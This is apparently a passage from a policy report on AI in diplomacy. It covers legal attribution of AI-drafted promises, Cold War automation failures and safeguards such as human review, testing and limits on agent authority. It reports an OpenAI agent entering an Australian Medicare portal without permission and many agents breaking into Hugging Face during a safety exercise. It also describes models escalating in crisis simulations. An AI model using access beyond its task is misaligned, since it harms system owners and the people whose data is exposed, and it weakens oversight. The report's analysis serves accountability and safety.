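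Suppose an AI tool drafts a post for a foreign minister's account and adds that the country will "never again charge foreign fishing boats port fees". If the minister deletes the post within an hour and explains the mistake, a court would be unlikely to find that the country intended to be bound. France, by contrast, made its promise in several statements by senior officials over months. But if the post stays online for half a year and other governments thank the minister for it, pointing out that AI wrote it will not help the country much, because courts judge a state's intentions mainly by what it says and does in public.

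A harder case is a ministry's chatbot that makes the same promise to anyone who asks. The chatbot appears on an official website, but its answers may be private and it lacks a minister's authority. The principles don't cover this case, and Papa (2022) reports that most scholars do not find them fully convincing. Papa also expects unilateral declarations to become more important as technology changes how governments make and communicate them.

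### How commercial law divides the risk

For decades, companies have used software to make contracts, so commercial lawyers have more experience with these problems. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after the chatbot on its website misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

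The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own. Under article 7, an action by such a system is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. An unexpected result alone does not change this.

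Countries can choose to add an article that protects the user from some unexpected actions by the system. Under it, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the fishing agreement were a commercial contract in a country with this rule, the parties could dispute both conditions. The first would not be met if the ministry's own tests had shown the agent adding terms to drafts. The second would probably be met if the talks had covered only storms and the agent suddenly offered repairs for nothing in return. Treaty law has no equally direct protection. Article 48 is mainly about the mistaken state's own assumptions and conduct, so the neighbour's suspicions would matter chiefly as evidence of bad faith or fraud. The commercial rule therefore seems fairer to a careful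 ministry whose neighbour noticed the mistake and kept quiet.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what counts as the other side's knowledge when programs trade with each other. An oversight at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had left its market short of orders. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether, a cryptocurrency, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoins each, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

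A majority of the court ruled that Quoine had broken its contract. The buyers had made a mistake, but B2C2's program only did what its programmer had written it to do. The majority therefore asked what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote it, and found that he had not set the fallback price to exploit other people's errors. Lord Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have seen an obvious mistake.

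The majority's test would be hard to apply to an LLM. B2C2's programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoins himself, but nobody at an AI company decided anything about repairs for fishing boats. A court could instead look at the officials who wrote the agent's instructions or, closer to Lord Mance's approach, ask what the neighbour should have realised on reading the draft.

Commercial parties can also settle such questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms that follow up the model law, though the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved. Foreign ministries could similarly agree before talks begin that nothing an agent sends will bind either side until a named official signs it. This would remove most of the doubt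 about the rubber stamp.

Whether the supplier has to pay usually depends on its contract with the ministry. The treaty rules don't decide the question, and UNCITRAL's model law leaves it to other law. Such contracts often limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. If the ministry pays €200,000 a year and the clause costs the country €5 million, a limit of one year's fees would leave the public with €4.8 million of the loss. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but only individuals can claim under them, for harm such as injury or damage to property. The neighbour has no contract with the supplier, so it would probably have to seek compensation from the ministry's government.

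### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and it was not working for any government. It reached non-public data, including aggregate statistics, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which used almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

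| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for reporting security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem and takes the portal offline |
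| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 23 November | The minister for government services tables the documents in parliament |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, including at least 29 after its staff had recorded the incident. The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An official had initially rated the incident's impact as low, and the agency's security staff concentrated on checking and fixing the problem.

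Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that Albanese called the delay "way too long" and the method of notification unacceptable. Altman declined to appear at the October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology.

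Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling those affected. He added that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical contacts rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia's ability to hold anyone accountable had therefore depended on the company reporting itself. The government was considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By the time of the hearing, the company had reported a separate breach to New South Wales within 48 hours.

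The prospect of parliamentary questions also affected officials. On 19 September, a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. When told it had not, the staff member suggested getting some advice to the institute that Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

The hearing provided some public accountability, but it couldn't determine whether anyone had committed a crime. A government taskforce was asked to examine that question and whether existing law was adequate. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, but OpenAI said its model had taken actions the company did not intend. This is close to the culpability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, although a court could still find that the company had breached a duty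 of care.

International law gave Australia little recourse. The agent's conduct would count as an act of the United States only if the American government had instructed, directed or controlled it, or had later adopted it as its own, and there is no public evidence of any of these. If another country's foreign ministry had been running the agent to look up health statistics, Australia could have treated the intrusion as that country's act and summoned its ambassador. The intrusion would have been that country's act even if the ministry had told the agent to use only public data. The two governments might still have argued over whether it was unlawful, because states disagree about when entering another government's computers breaches international law.

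## How earlier automation in statecraft failed

Australia took 83 days to learn of the breach of its Medicare portal, and only did so because OpenAI reported it. In earlier cases of automation in statecraft, people took between a few seconds and several years to notice the error. We can compare these cases by what the government automated, what went wrong, who noticed, how long the correction took and who was held accountable.

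### The telegraph and the pace of decisions

Although the telegraph only carried messages, it affected who made decisions. An ambassador who waited weeks for instructions often had to act alone. Once a capital could reply within hours, ministers could decide instead, and others expected them to do so quickly. In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Paull Nickles studied this change through three crises: the War of 1812, the *Trent* affair of 1861 and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917.

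Slow communication did harm in 1812. On 16 June, Britain announced that it would lift trade restrictions, one of America's main grievances. The United States declared war two days later, weeks before the news could cross the Atlantic.

The *Trent* affair is the usual example of delay helping. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys bound for Europe. The first Atlantic cable had failed three years earlier, so the news reached London by ship on 27 November. The British cabinet drafted a demand for the envoys' release and an apology. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softened the draft by adding the hope that the American captain had acted without orders.

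The demand reached Washington on 18 December. Lord Lyons, the British minister there, let Secretary of State William Seward see it unofficially but waited until 23 December to present it formally, which started a seven-day deadline. By then American excitement over the capture had cooled somewhat, and President Lincoln's cabinet agreed on 26 December to free the envoys. With a working cable, London might have sent the harsher draft within a day and ordered Lyons to deliver it at once.

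But a cable could also have helped. On 30 November, Seward had written to London that the captain had acted without orders. His letter arrived in mid-December, after the British demand had sailed and Britain had begun sending troops to Canada. Slow mail gave people time to calm down or reword a text, but it also delayed information that both governments needed.

Lyons's patience depended on the discretion his foreign secretary had given him. A faster connection makes such discretion easier to take away. But according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Under the Wire*, Nickles concluded that the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats abroad of their autonomy, contrary to a common assumption.

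The telegraph also made messages easier to intercept. In January 1917, Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, sent Mexico an offer of an alliance against the United States. Britain had cut Germany's Atlantic cables, so his ministry sent the offer over an American diplomatic line that Washington had let Germany use for peace messages. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers read the offer. Germany learned of the leak about six weeks later, when American newspapers printed the text. Zimmermann publicly confirmed it was genuine, and the affair helped bring the United States into the First World War.

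### The Soviet score for the danger of war

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model to estimate whether the United States was becoming strong enough to risk a surprise attack. The programme is usually called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, published it.

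The model scored the Soviet Union's combined military, economic and political power on a scale where American power was always 100. It used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. It reportedly gave weight to the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered the data.

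| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A low score was a sign of danger only if they were right, and the score did not test that assumption. The score could also fall without any hostile act. For example, a civilian economic boom that raised overall American power by 12.5 per cent would have lowered a score of 45 to 40 (45 ÷ 1.125).

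The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recorded a claim that Moscow would strike first within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had planned a first strike based on the scores, and the model did not appear to be part of any military plan.

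### How the reporting rules rewarded alarm

KGB officers abroad also had to look for signs of a coming attack. Some signs were sensible, such as unusual movements of nuclear weapons. Others were everyday events that might, in theory, precede a war: full car parks at government buildings, appeals for blood donors, the mass slaughter of livestock, or movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

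In February 1983, headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. In London, none of the political officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station still kept sending alarming material because Moscow kept asking for it. In March 1984, it took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". Headquarters also praised the station's report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

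The report about blood donors was probably true. Britain holds blood drives in peaceful years too, but the station's reports usually left out such context. An officer risked little by reporting a blood drive and might have had to explain leaving one out. The advisory board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal for releasing nuclear weapons. The board thought that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYAN could not have persuaded them because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues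 that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services settled the final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, considered the programme a waste of time.

The two accounts may partly describe different things, because the name RYAN covered both the scoring model and the later search for signs of attack. Miles has the better evidence on whether a computer nearly started a war. He used East European archives and shows that most of the case for a near-war rests on one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. But the reporting rules could do harm without a working computer, because people in Moscow also read the cables.

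RYAN lost importance mainly because the attack never came. By late 1984, KGB officers thought the official instructions about it were becoming a ritual. When the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with an expletive. The programme lasted until late 1991, and no Soviet official seems to have been held publicly accountable for it.

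### False missile warnings

American and Soviet warning systems had the narrower task of detecting missiles already in flight. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet attack. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that test data had got into the live warning system. Officers took three minutes to recognise the error, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

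The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes one such alarm, in which an officer woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report an attack. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, while other accounts place it in June 1980.

*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from the defense secretary to Carter, describes three more false warnings in the spring of 1980. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour, and bomber crews started their engines. Technicians then changed the software to recognise the error if it recurred, but when a similar error occurred on 6 June, the new software did not immediately identify it.

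All three warnings came from a faulty 46-cent chip in a NORAD computer. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the format of a real warning but reported zero missiles. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so the command posts received reports of hundreds or thousands of missiles. NORAD later changed the format of the test messages and had the system check outgoing messages for errors.

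These errors received more official scrutiny than RYAN did. A NORAD (1980) review board spent about four months on the November alarm. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980 in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The GAO said it had warned the Air Force about NORAD's computers, but the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms. The scrutiny did not end the false warnings, which the GAO (1985) told Congress were still occurring five years later.

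On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov said his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

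### Britain's visa tool

A less dramatic failure involved consular work. From 2015, Britain's Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications, according to Personnel Today's *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm*. The "streaming tool" rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and the colour affected how officials handled the case, according to EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using 'Visa Streaming' Algorithm* (2020). Nationality was one factor in the rating. Officials still made the final decision.

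The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a technology-focused legal group, challenged the tool in the High Court in June 2020. They argued that it was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The charity's lawyers also argued that the ratings encouraged confirmation bias because officials looked for reasons to agree with them, according to *Monckton Chambers' account* of the case.

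Refusals can also make a nationality look riskier than it is. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, the first rated red and the second green, and that 100 in each group have a real problem in their application. Officials check the red group carefully and find 80 of the problems, but they check the green group quickly and find only 20. The refusal rates are 8 per cent and 2 per cent, so a tool that learned from refusals would rate the first country four times as risky the next year, even though problems were equally common in both groups.

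In a letter of 3 August, the government agreed to stop using the visa algorithm from 7 August and to redesign it by 30 October, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. In the meantime, officials would sort applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel, and ignore nationality. The Home Office rejected the charge of racial discrimination, HuffPost UK reported. The case ended "without the need for a court decision" (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*), so no judge decided whether the tool had been unlawful. The published accounts don't give the number of people it wrongly delayed or refused.

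### How the cases compare with present-day AI

| Case | What the government handed over | What went wrong | Who noticed | Time to correct | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann telegram, 1917 | Carrying a secret message | Britain intercepted it | Britain at once, Germany from the press | Too late after about six weeks | The foreign secretary, in public |
| RYAN, 1980s | Estimating the danger of attack | A score built on an untested assumption, and reports that officers doubted | KGB officers in London | Less urgent by late 1984, ended in 1991 | Apparently nobody in public |
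| US missile warnings, 1979–80 | Detecting missiles | Test data and a faulty chip | Officers on duty | Minutes for most alarms, months for the causes | NORAD and the Air Force, to Congress |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Detecting missiles | Sunlight on clouds | The duty officer | Minutes for the alarm, longer for the cause | Nobody in public at the time |
| UK visa tool, 2015–20 | Sorting applicants | Nationality affected the rating | Campaigners | Five years, or two months after the legal challenge | The Home Office, which denied discrimination |
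| LLMs today | Translating, summarising, drafting and advising | Fabrications, omissions and changes of tone | Readers who know the subject | The same day for the map in Rio, perhaps never for an internal summary | Usually the ministry that used the text |

Several causes of the older failures remain. A chatbot can repeat planted propaganda as news, much as NORAD's computers processed test data as real. An official who asks an LLM for five signs that a neighbour is preparing for war creates a problem similar to the KGB's demand for a report every two weeks, because the LLM will usually give five even if there is only one or none. Ministers can also still trust a score without asking what it measures. The advisory board suspected that the RYAN model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, and a percentage from an AI forecaster might appeal to ministers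 today for a similar reason.

Today's AI also differs greatly from these earlier systems. NORAD's faulty chip affected only warnings of missile attack. If a ministry uses one LLM for translation, summaries and drafting, the same weakness could affect all three, and a translation might agree with a summary because both contain the same mistake. Rival governments in the Cold War also built their own systems, so a faulty American chip could not make Soviet screens show an attack. Today, two governments may rely on the same supplier's model.

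The RYAN model reportedly produced the number 45, and a sceptical minister could ask how anyone had reached it. An LLM can also generate several fluent paragraphs of reasons for its estimate. A minister who reads them may have fewer questions, even though the reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at the estimate.

Older systems were often easier to repair. Once technicians found the faulty chip, they could replace it, and the Home Office could stop using nationality in its ratings. An LLM has no comparable chip to replace or list of nationalities to remove. If it treats applicants from one country more harshly, the cause may be spread across billions of parameters. Removing the country's name from applications may not help if the model can infer it from a place of birth.

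But this difference is easy to exaggerate. The visa tool's workings were secret, and EPIC said its algorithm was not transparent. Engineers could inspect the machine at NORAD, yet the first repair did not work properly. LLMs are in one respect easier to examine than RYAN was, because a researcher can give a model the same application a thousand times and change only the nationality. Nobody outside the KGB could test RYAN in a similar way.

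Most diplomatic uses of AI also allow more time to catch errors than missile warning did. Staff had to find an error in a missile warning within minutes, while a foreign ministry can usually wait until morning to send a letter. The *Trent* affair suggests that the extra time helps only if someone uses it to reread the text or find a missing fact.

### Whether a person saved the day

Petrov's judgement depended on the information and the time he had. People often draw a simpler lesson from the false alarms, that a human saved the world from a machine, and it is most persuasive in his case.

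Petrov knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar could have confirmed an attack only once the missiles came over the horizon. According to the advisory board, Soviet satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of missiles from American soil, and the leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response. Petrov therefore had some time to think, but he had to decide before radar could confirm an attack. He later said that he had never been certain. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors might still have doubted an attack if he had reported one.

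The American officers were in a better position than Brzezinski because they could check with the radar and satellite stations directly. Those stations had detected nothing, which gave the officers good evidence that the screens were wrong. Brzezinski had only what the caller told him. He was about to pass the warning to the president, and learned only from another call that it was false.

During Able Archer, American officers in Europe had little information. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces there, saw that Soviet forces had raised their alert level and advised against raising the American level in response. The board praised this restraint but wrote that the officers had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots may have prevented a great deal if the board is right, or nothing if Miles is right that Soviet leaders never feared an attack,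 and no one could have known which at the time.

Other people had plenty of time and information but did not stop the error, because they had no good reason to challenge the system. KGB officers in London could see that the city was not preparing for war, yet they sent reports suggesting it might be because headquarters rewarded alarm. British visa officials had the whole application in front of them, but the tool's rating was part of the normal procedure, and they worked with it for five years before outsiders forced the government to drop the tool.

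We also remember officers who were right to distrust a machine better than those who were wrong to. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took their call was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. People can also make terrible mistakes without a false alarm from a computer. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's decision, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The head of KGB foreign intelligence said afterwards that they had been sure it was spying.

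Real attacks are much rarer than false alarms, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the evidence would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but would have been wrong at Pearl Harbor.

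## Which safeguards have been tested

Foreign ministries that describe their AI tools usually say that a person checks the output. The State Department's translators review every machine draft, for example, and British consular officers approve or edit each AI reply. The number of errors they catch depends on their time, their knowledge of the subject and their willingness to disagree with a machine. A ministry can also change a model's instructions, test it before use, limit what it does on its own, keep records and make arrangements with other governments. All of these take time or make the AI less useful.

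### Human review

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias by asking people to identify aircraft as belonging to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan, France and the United States. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Four of the eight versions of the advice were wrong.

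People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology. If so, a ministry that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to AI might make them trust it more without making them better at finding its mistakes. But nobody in the experiment was trained, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

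These percentages include changes of answer that corrected a mistake, so a low figure could also mean that people ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn also measured how often AI-prompted changes were right, which is more informative. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers less. They also responded to how the survey described the AI, following its advice about 20 per cent of the time when it had "undergone extensive testing" and 16 per cent when it was still in testing. People with low practice scores followed the advice at much the same rate under both descriptions. A warning label on a ministry's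 chatbot may therefore have the most effect on officers who are already good at the task and have the least need for the warning.

A diplomat checking a letter has more than the ten seconds allowed in the experiment and usually knows the subject, but a letter can be wrong in many more ways than an aircraft identification. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how many bad drafts a foreign ministry would let through.

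### The price of a careful check

Suppose a ministry produces 1,000 AI drafts a week and ten of them (1 per cent) contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors misses one a week, and a reviewer who catches 60 per cent misses four. The table is based on the assumption that the difference comes from the time spent on each draft.

| Type of review | Minutes per draft | Staff hours a week | Serious errors missed a week | Missed in a year |
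|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 33 | 4 | 208 |
| Careful | 6 | 100 | 1 | 52 |

The careful review takes 67 more hours a week and catches three more errors, or about 22 hours of work for each extra error. That is worthwhile if the error is an unapproved clause in a treaty, but probably not if it is the wrong opening time for a consulate.

The ministry could reserve careful review for drafts that go to other governments. If there are 100 of these, total review time would rise from 33 hours to 40. Missed errors would fall only from 4 a week to 3.7, because most errors are in the other 900 drafts. However, a serious error would reach another government about once every ten weeks instead of once every two and a half.

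A second reviewer may add little protection. If drafts contain ten errors a week, one reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them would miss four. Adding a second who independently catches 60 per cent would cut that to 1.6, but the number could stay close to four if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and skims the draft.

Reviewers may also become less alert because 990 of the 1,000 drafts are fine. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Reading a letter is a different task, but errors in the drafts are similarly rare.

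Airports keep screeners alert by occasionally projecting a fake weapon onto their displays. A foreign ministry could similarly plant known errors in some drafts and count how many its reviewers find. This would keep the reviewers alert and show whether they catch 90 per cent of errors or 60, which the ministry otherwise has no way of knowing. It would need software to make sure that no planted errors were sent outside the ministry.

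### When junior diplomats stop drafting

Junior diplomats learn their trade by drafting. If AI takes over that work, a ministry's staff could slowly become worse at reviewing, even if the ministry still requires a person to review everything.

The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, and changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop.

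Junior diplomats, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey is closer to their case. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which largely prevented the harm. A ministry could try the same with new officers by setting its chatbot to ask questions about their drafts and point out weak passages without rewriting them.

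The ministry could also require each junior officer to write two texts a week without AI. If each took an hour longer, this would use up the two hours a week that the average StateChat user reportedly saves. The ministry may therefore have to give up most of the time it bought the tool to save for new staff. Senior officers could keep more of that time, but the Polish doctors were senior too, so experience may not protect officers from losing skills.

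### Changing the model's instructions

Models often escalated in the simulated crises that alarmed researchers. Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical training could reduce this escalation. They reused Rivera and colleagues' simulation of eight imaginary countries, starting from the scenario without a conflict. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran the simulation ten times with each change they tested.

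One change lowered the temperature, making the model's choices less random. The others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to balance aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
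| Request to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Providing facts about escalation made little difference, but asking for some written thoughts on de-escalating cut the escalation score by more than half. It also reduced the number of nuclear actions across the ten games from about six to zero.

The countries still escalated over time, only more slowly. With the de-escalation request, the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the unchanged game. A longer crisis might therefore have reached the same level.

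The score also counts any de-escalation as an improvement. A country that let a neighbour take a province without protest would score very well, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether countries achieved their aims. They also write that some escalation is desirable in a real crisis and that the advice should fit the user's needs. A ministry that tells its model to de-escalate will get milder advice, but it won't learn whether that advice was right. If a rival discovered the instruction, it could push harder and expect the model to recommend patience.

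A lower temperature works for a different reason. It makes a model more predictable by making it pick its most likely choice more often. If a model would normally choose talks 70 per cent of the time and an air strike 30 per cent of the time, it will choose talks almost every time at a temperature near zero. If the percentages were reversed, it would choose the strike almost every time. A lower temperature helped in this experiment because Mistral's most likely choices happened to be fairly mild.

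It is uncertain how well these results apply to newer models, and Elbaum and Panter call for others to repeat the experiment with them. Newer models generally follow instructions better, so a request to consider de-escalation might work at least as well. But many of them already reason at length before they answer, so such a request may add less. In the 2026 nuclear games, the models had to assess the situation and predict the opponent's move on every turn, and most still reached the nuclear level, so reflection alone evidently doesn't prevent escalation when the rules reward it. Some newer models also don't let users change the temperature.

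A ministry can try the extra words quickly, since they take a minute to write. Checking that they work takes more work, because the ministry would have to repeat the check after each update of the model.

### Testing before use

Few published studies could help a ministry with such checks. In July 2026, Pozniak and Sania reported a search of 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects, published between 2018 and April 2026. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find the most promising candidates, sorted 1,370 of these with the help of an LLM, and checked the important cases themselves. They found 12 relevant papers. Five tested AI on real foreign policy questions, such as territorial disputes and war games about actual countries, and the other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

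The true number is higher, because the list leaves out Elbaum and Panter's experiment and the 2025 benchmark by CSIS and Scale AI, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in their paper. The researchers checked 500 of the records that the keyword search had rejected and found no relevant papers, but even a random sample of that size could miss a few hundred among the nearly 80,000. Governments may also run secret tests. Even five times as many papers would be few for a field with such serious consequences.

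Pozniak and Sania argue that researchers should divide what ministries do into limited tasks and test models on each one separately, rather than rank models by how good they are at foreign policy in general. People would then combine the results and make the decisions.

| Task | What the AI produces | What a test would check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the parties | Each party's interests and constraints | Sources, omissions, signs of uncertainty |
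| Detecting escalation | A risk assessment with links to evidence | False alarms, accurate probabilities, missing caveats |
| Suggesting options | A menu of policies | Trade-offs, legal limits, peaceful alternatives |
| Reviewing a draft | A list of risky clauses and obligations | Accurate citations, ambiguous wording |
| Monitoring an agreement | A judgement on compliance | Conflicting sources, consistency over time |

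They also want researchers to compare people working alone, the model working alone and the two together. Suppose a ministry plants 40 errors in old treaty drafts. Its lawyers find 28 on their own, the model finds 30, and lawyers who have seen the model's list find 31. The list helps the lawyers find only three more errors, probably because they mostly checked the passages the model had flagged. A test of the model alone would have shown it finding more errors than the lawyers, but not how little it helped them.

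Limited tasks are much easier to score than "good diplomacy", but errors can build up across them. If a system does each of the five tasks correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 77 per cent of the time. The people who combine the results may catch some of the errors, but they can't easily notice a party that is missing from the map made in the first task. A ministry would therefore also need to test the whole process now and then, perhaps by running it on a past negotiation.

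Experienced diplomats have to spend time writing the test scenarios and judging the answers. A published test can also end up in a model's training data, and a rival can use the results to find the system's weaknesses. Pozniak and Sania therefore suggest restricting access to the most sensitive tests, which would make it harder for outsiders to check a ministry's claims. They also concede that better tests could help governments build better tools for coercion and deception.

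### Limits on authority

As with offers in a negotiation, it is safer to give an agent no way to send messages than to tell it not to send them. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal had only been asked to research medical spending. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A foreign ministry should therefore give an agent only the passwords and network access its task needs.

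Limits on an agent slow it down. If two ministries' agents need 12 messages to arrange a meeting, they might finish in a minute on their own, but the exchange would take six hours if an official took half an hour to approve each message. Each ministry could let its agent settle times and rooms by itself but require approval for anything else.

However, it is hard to know in advance which details are harmless. In the winter of 1968–69, the parties to the Paris talks on Vietnam argued for weeks about the shape of the table because the seating implied which of them counted as separate sides. An AI agent authorized to arrange the room might have accepted the first table offered without recognizing that the choice mattered diplomatically.

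### Records of AI use

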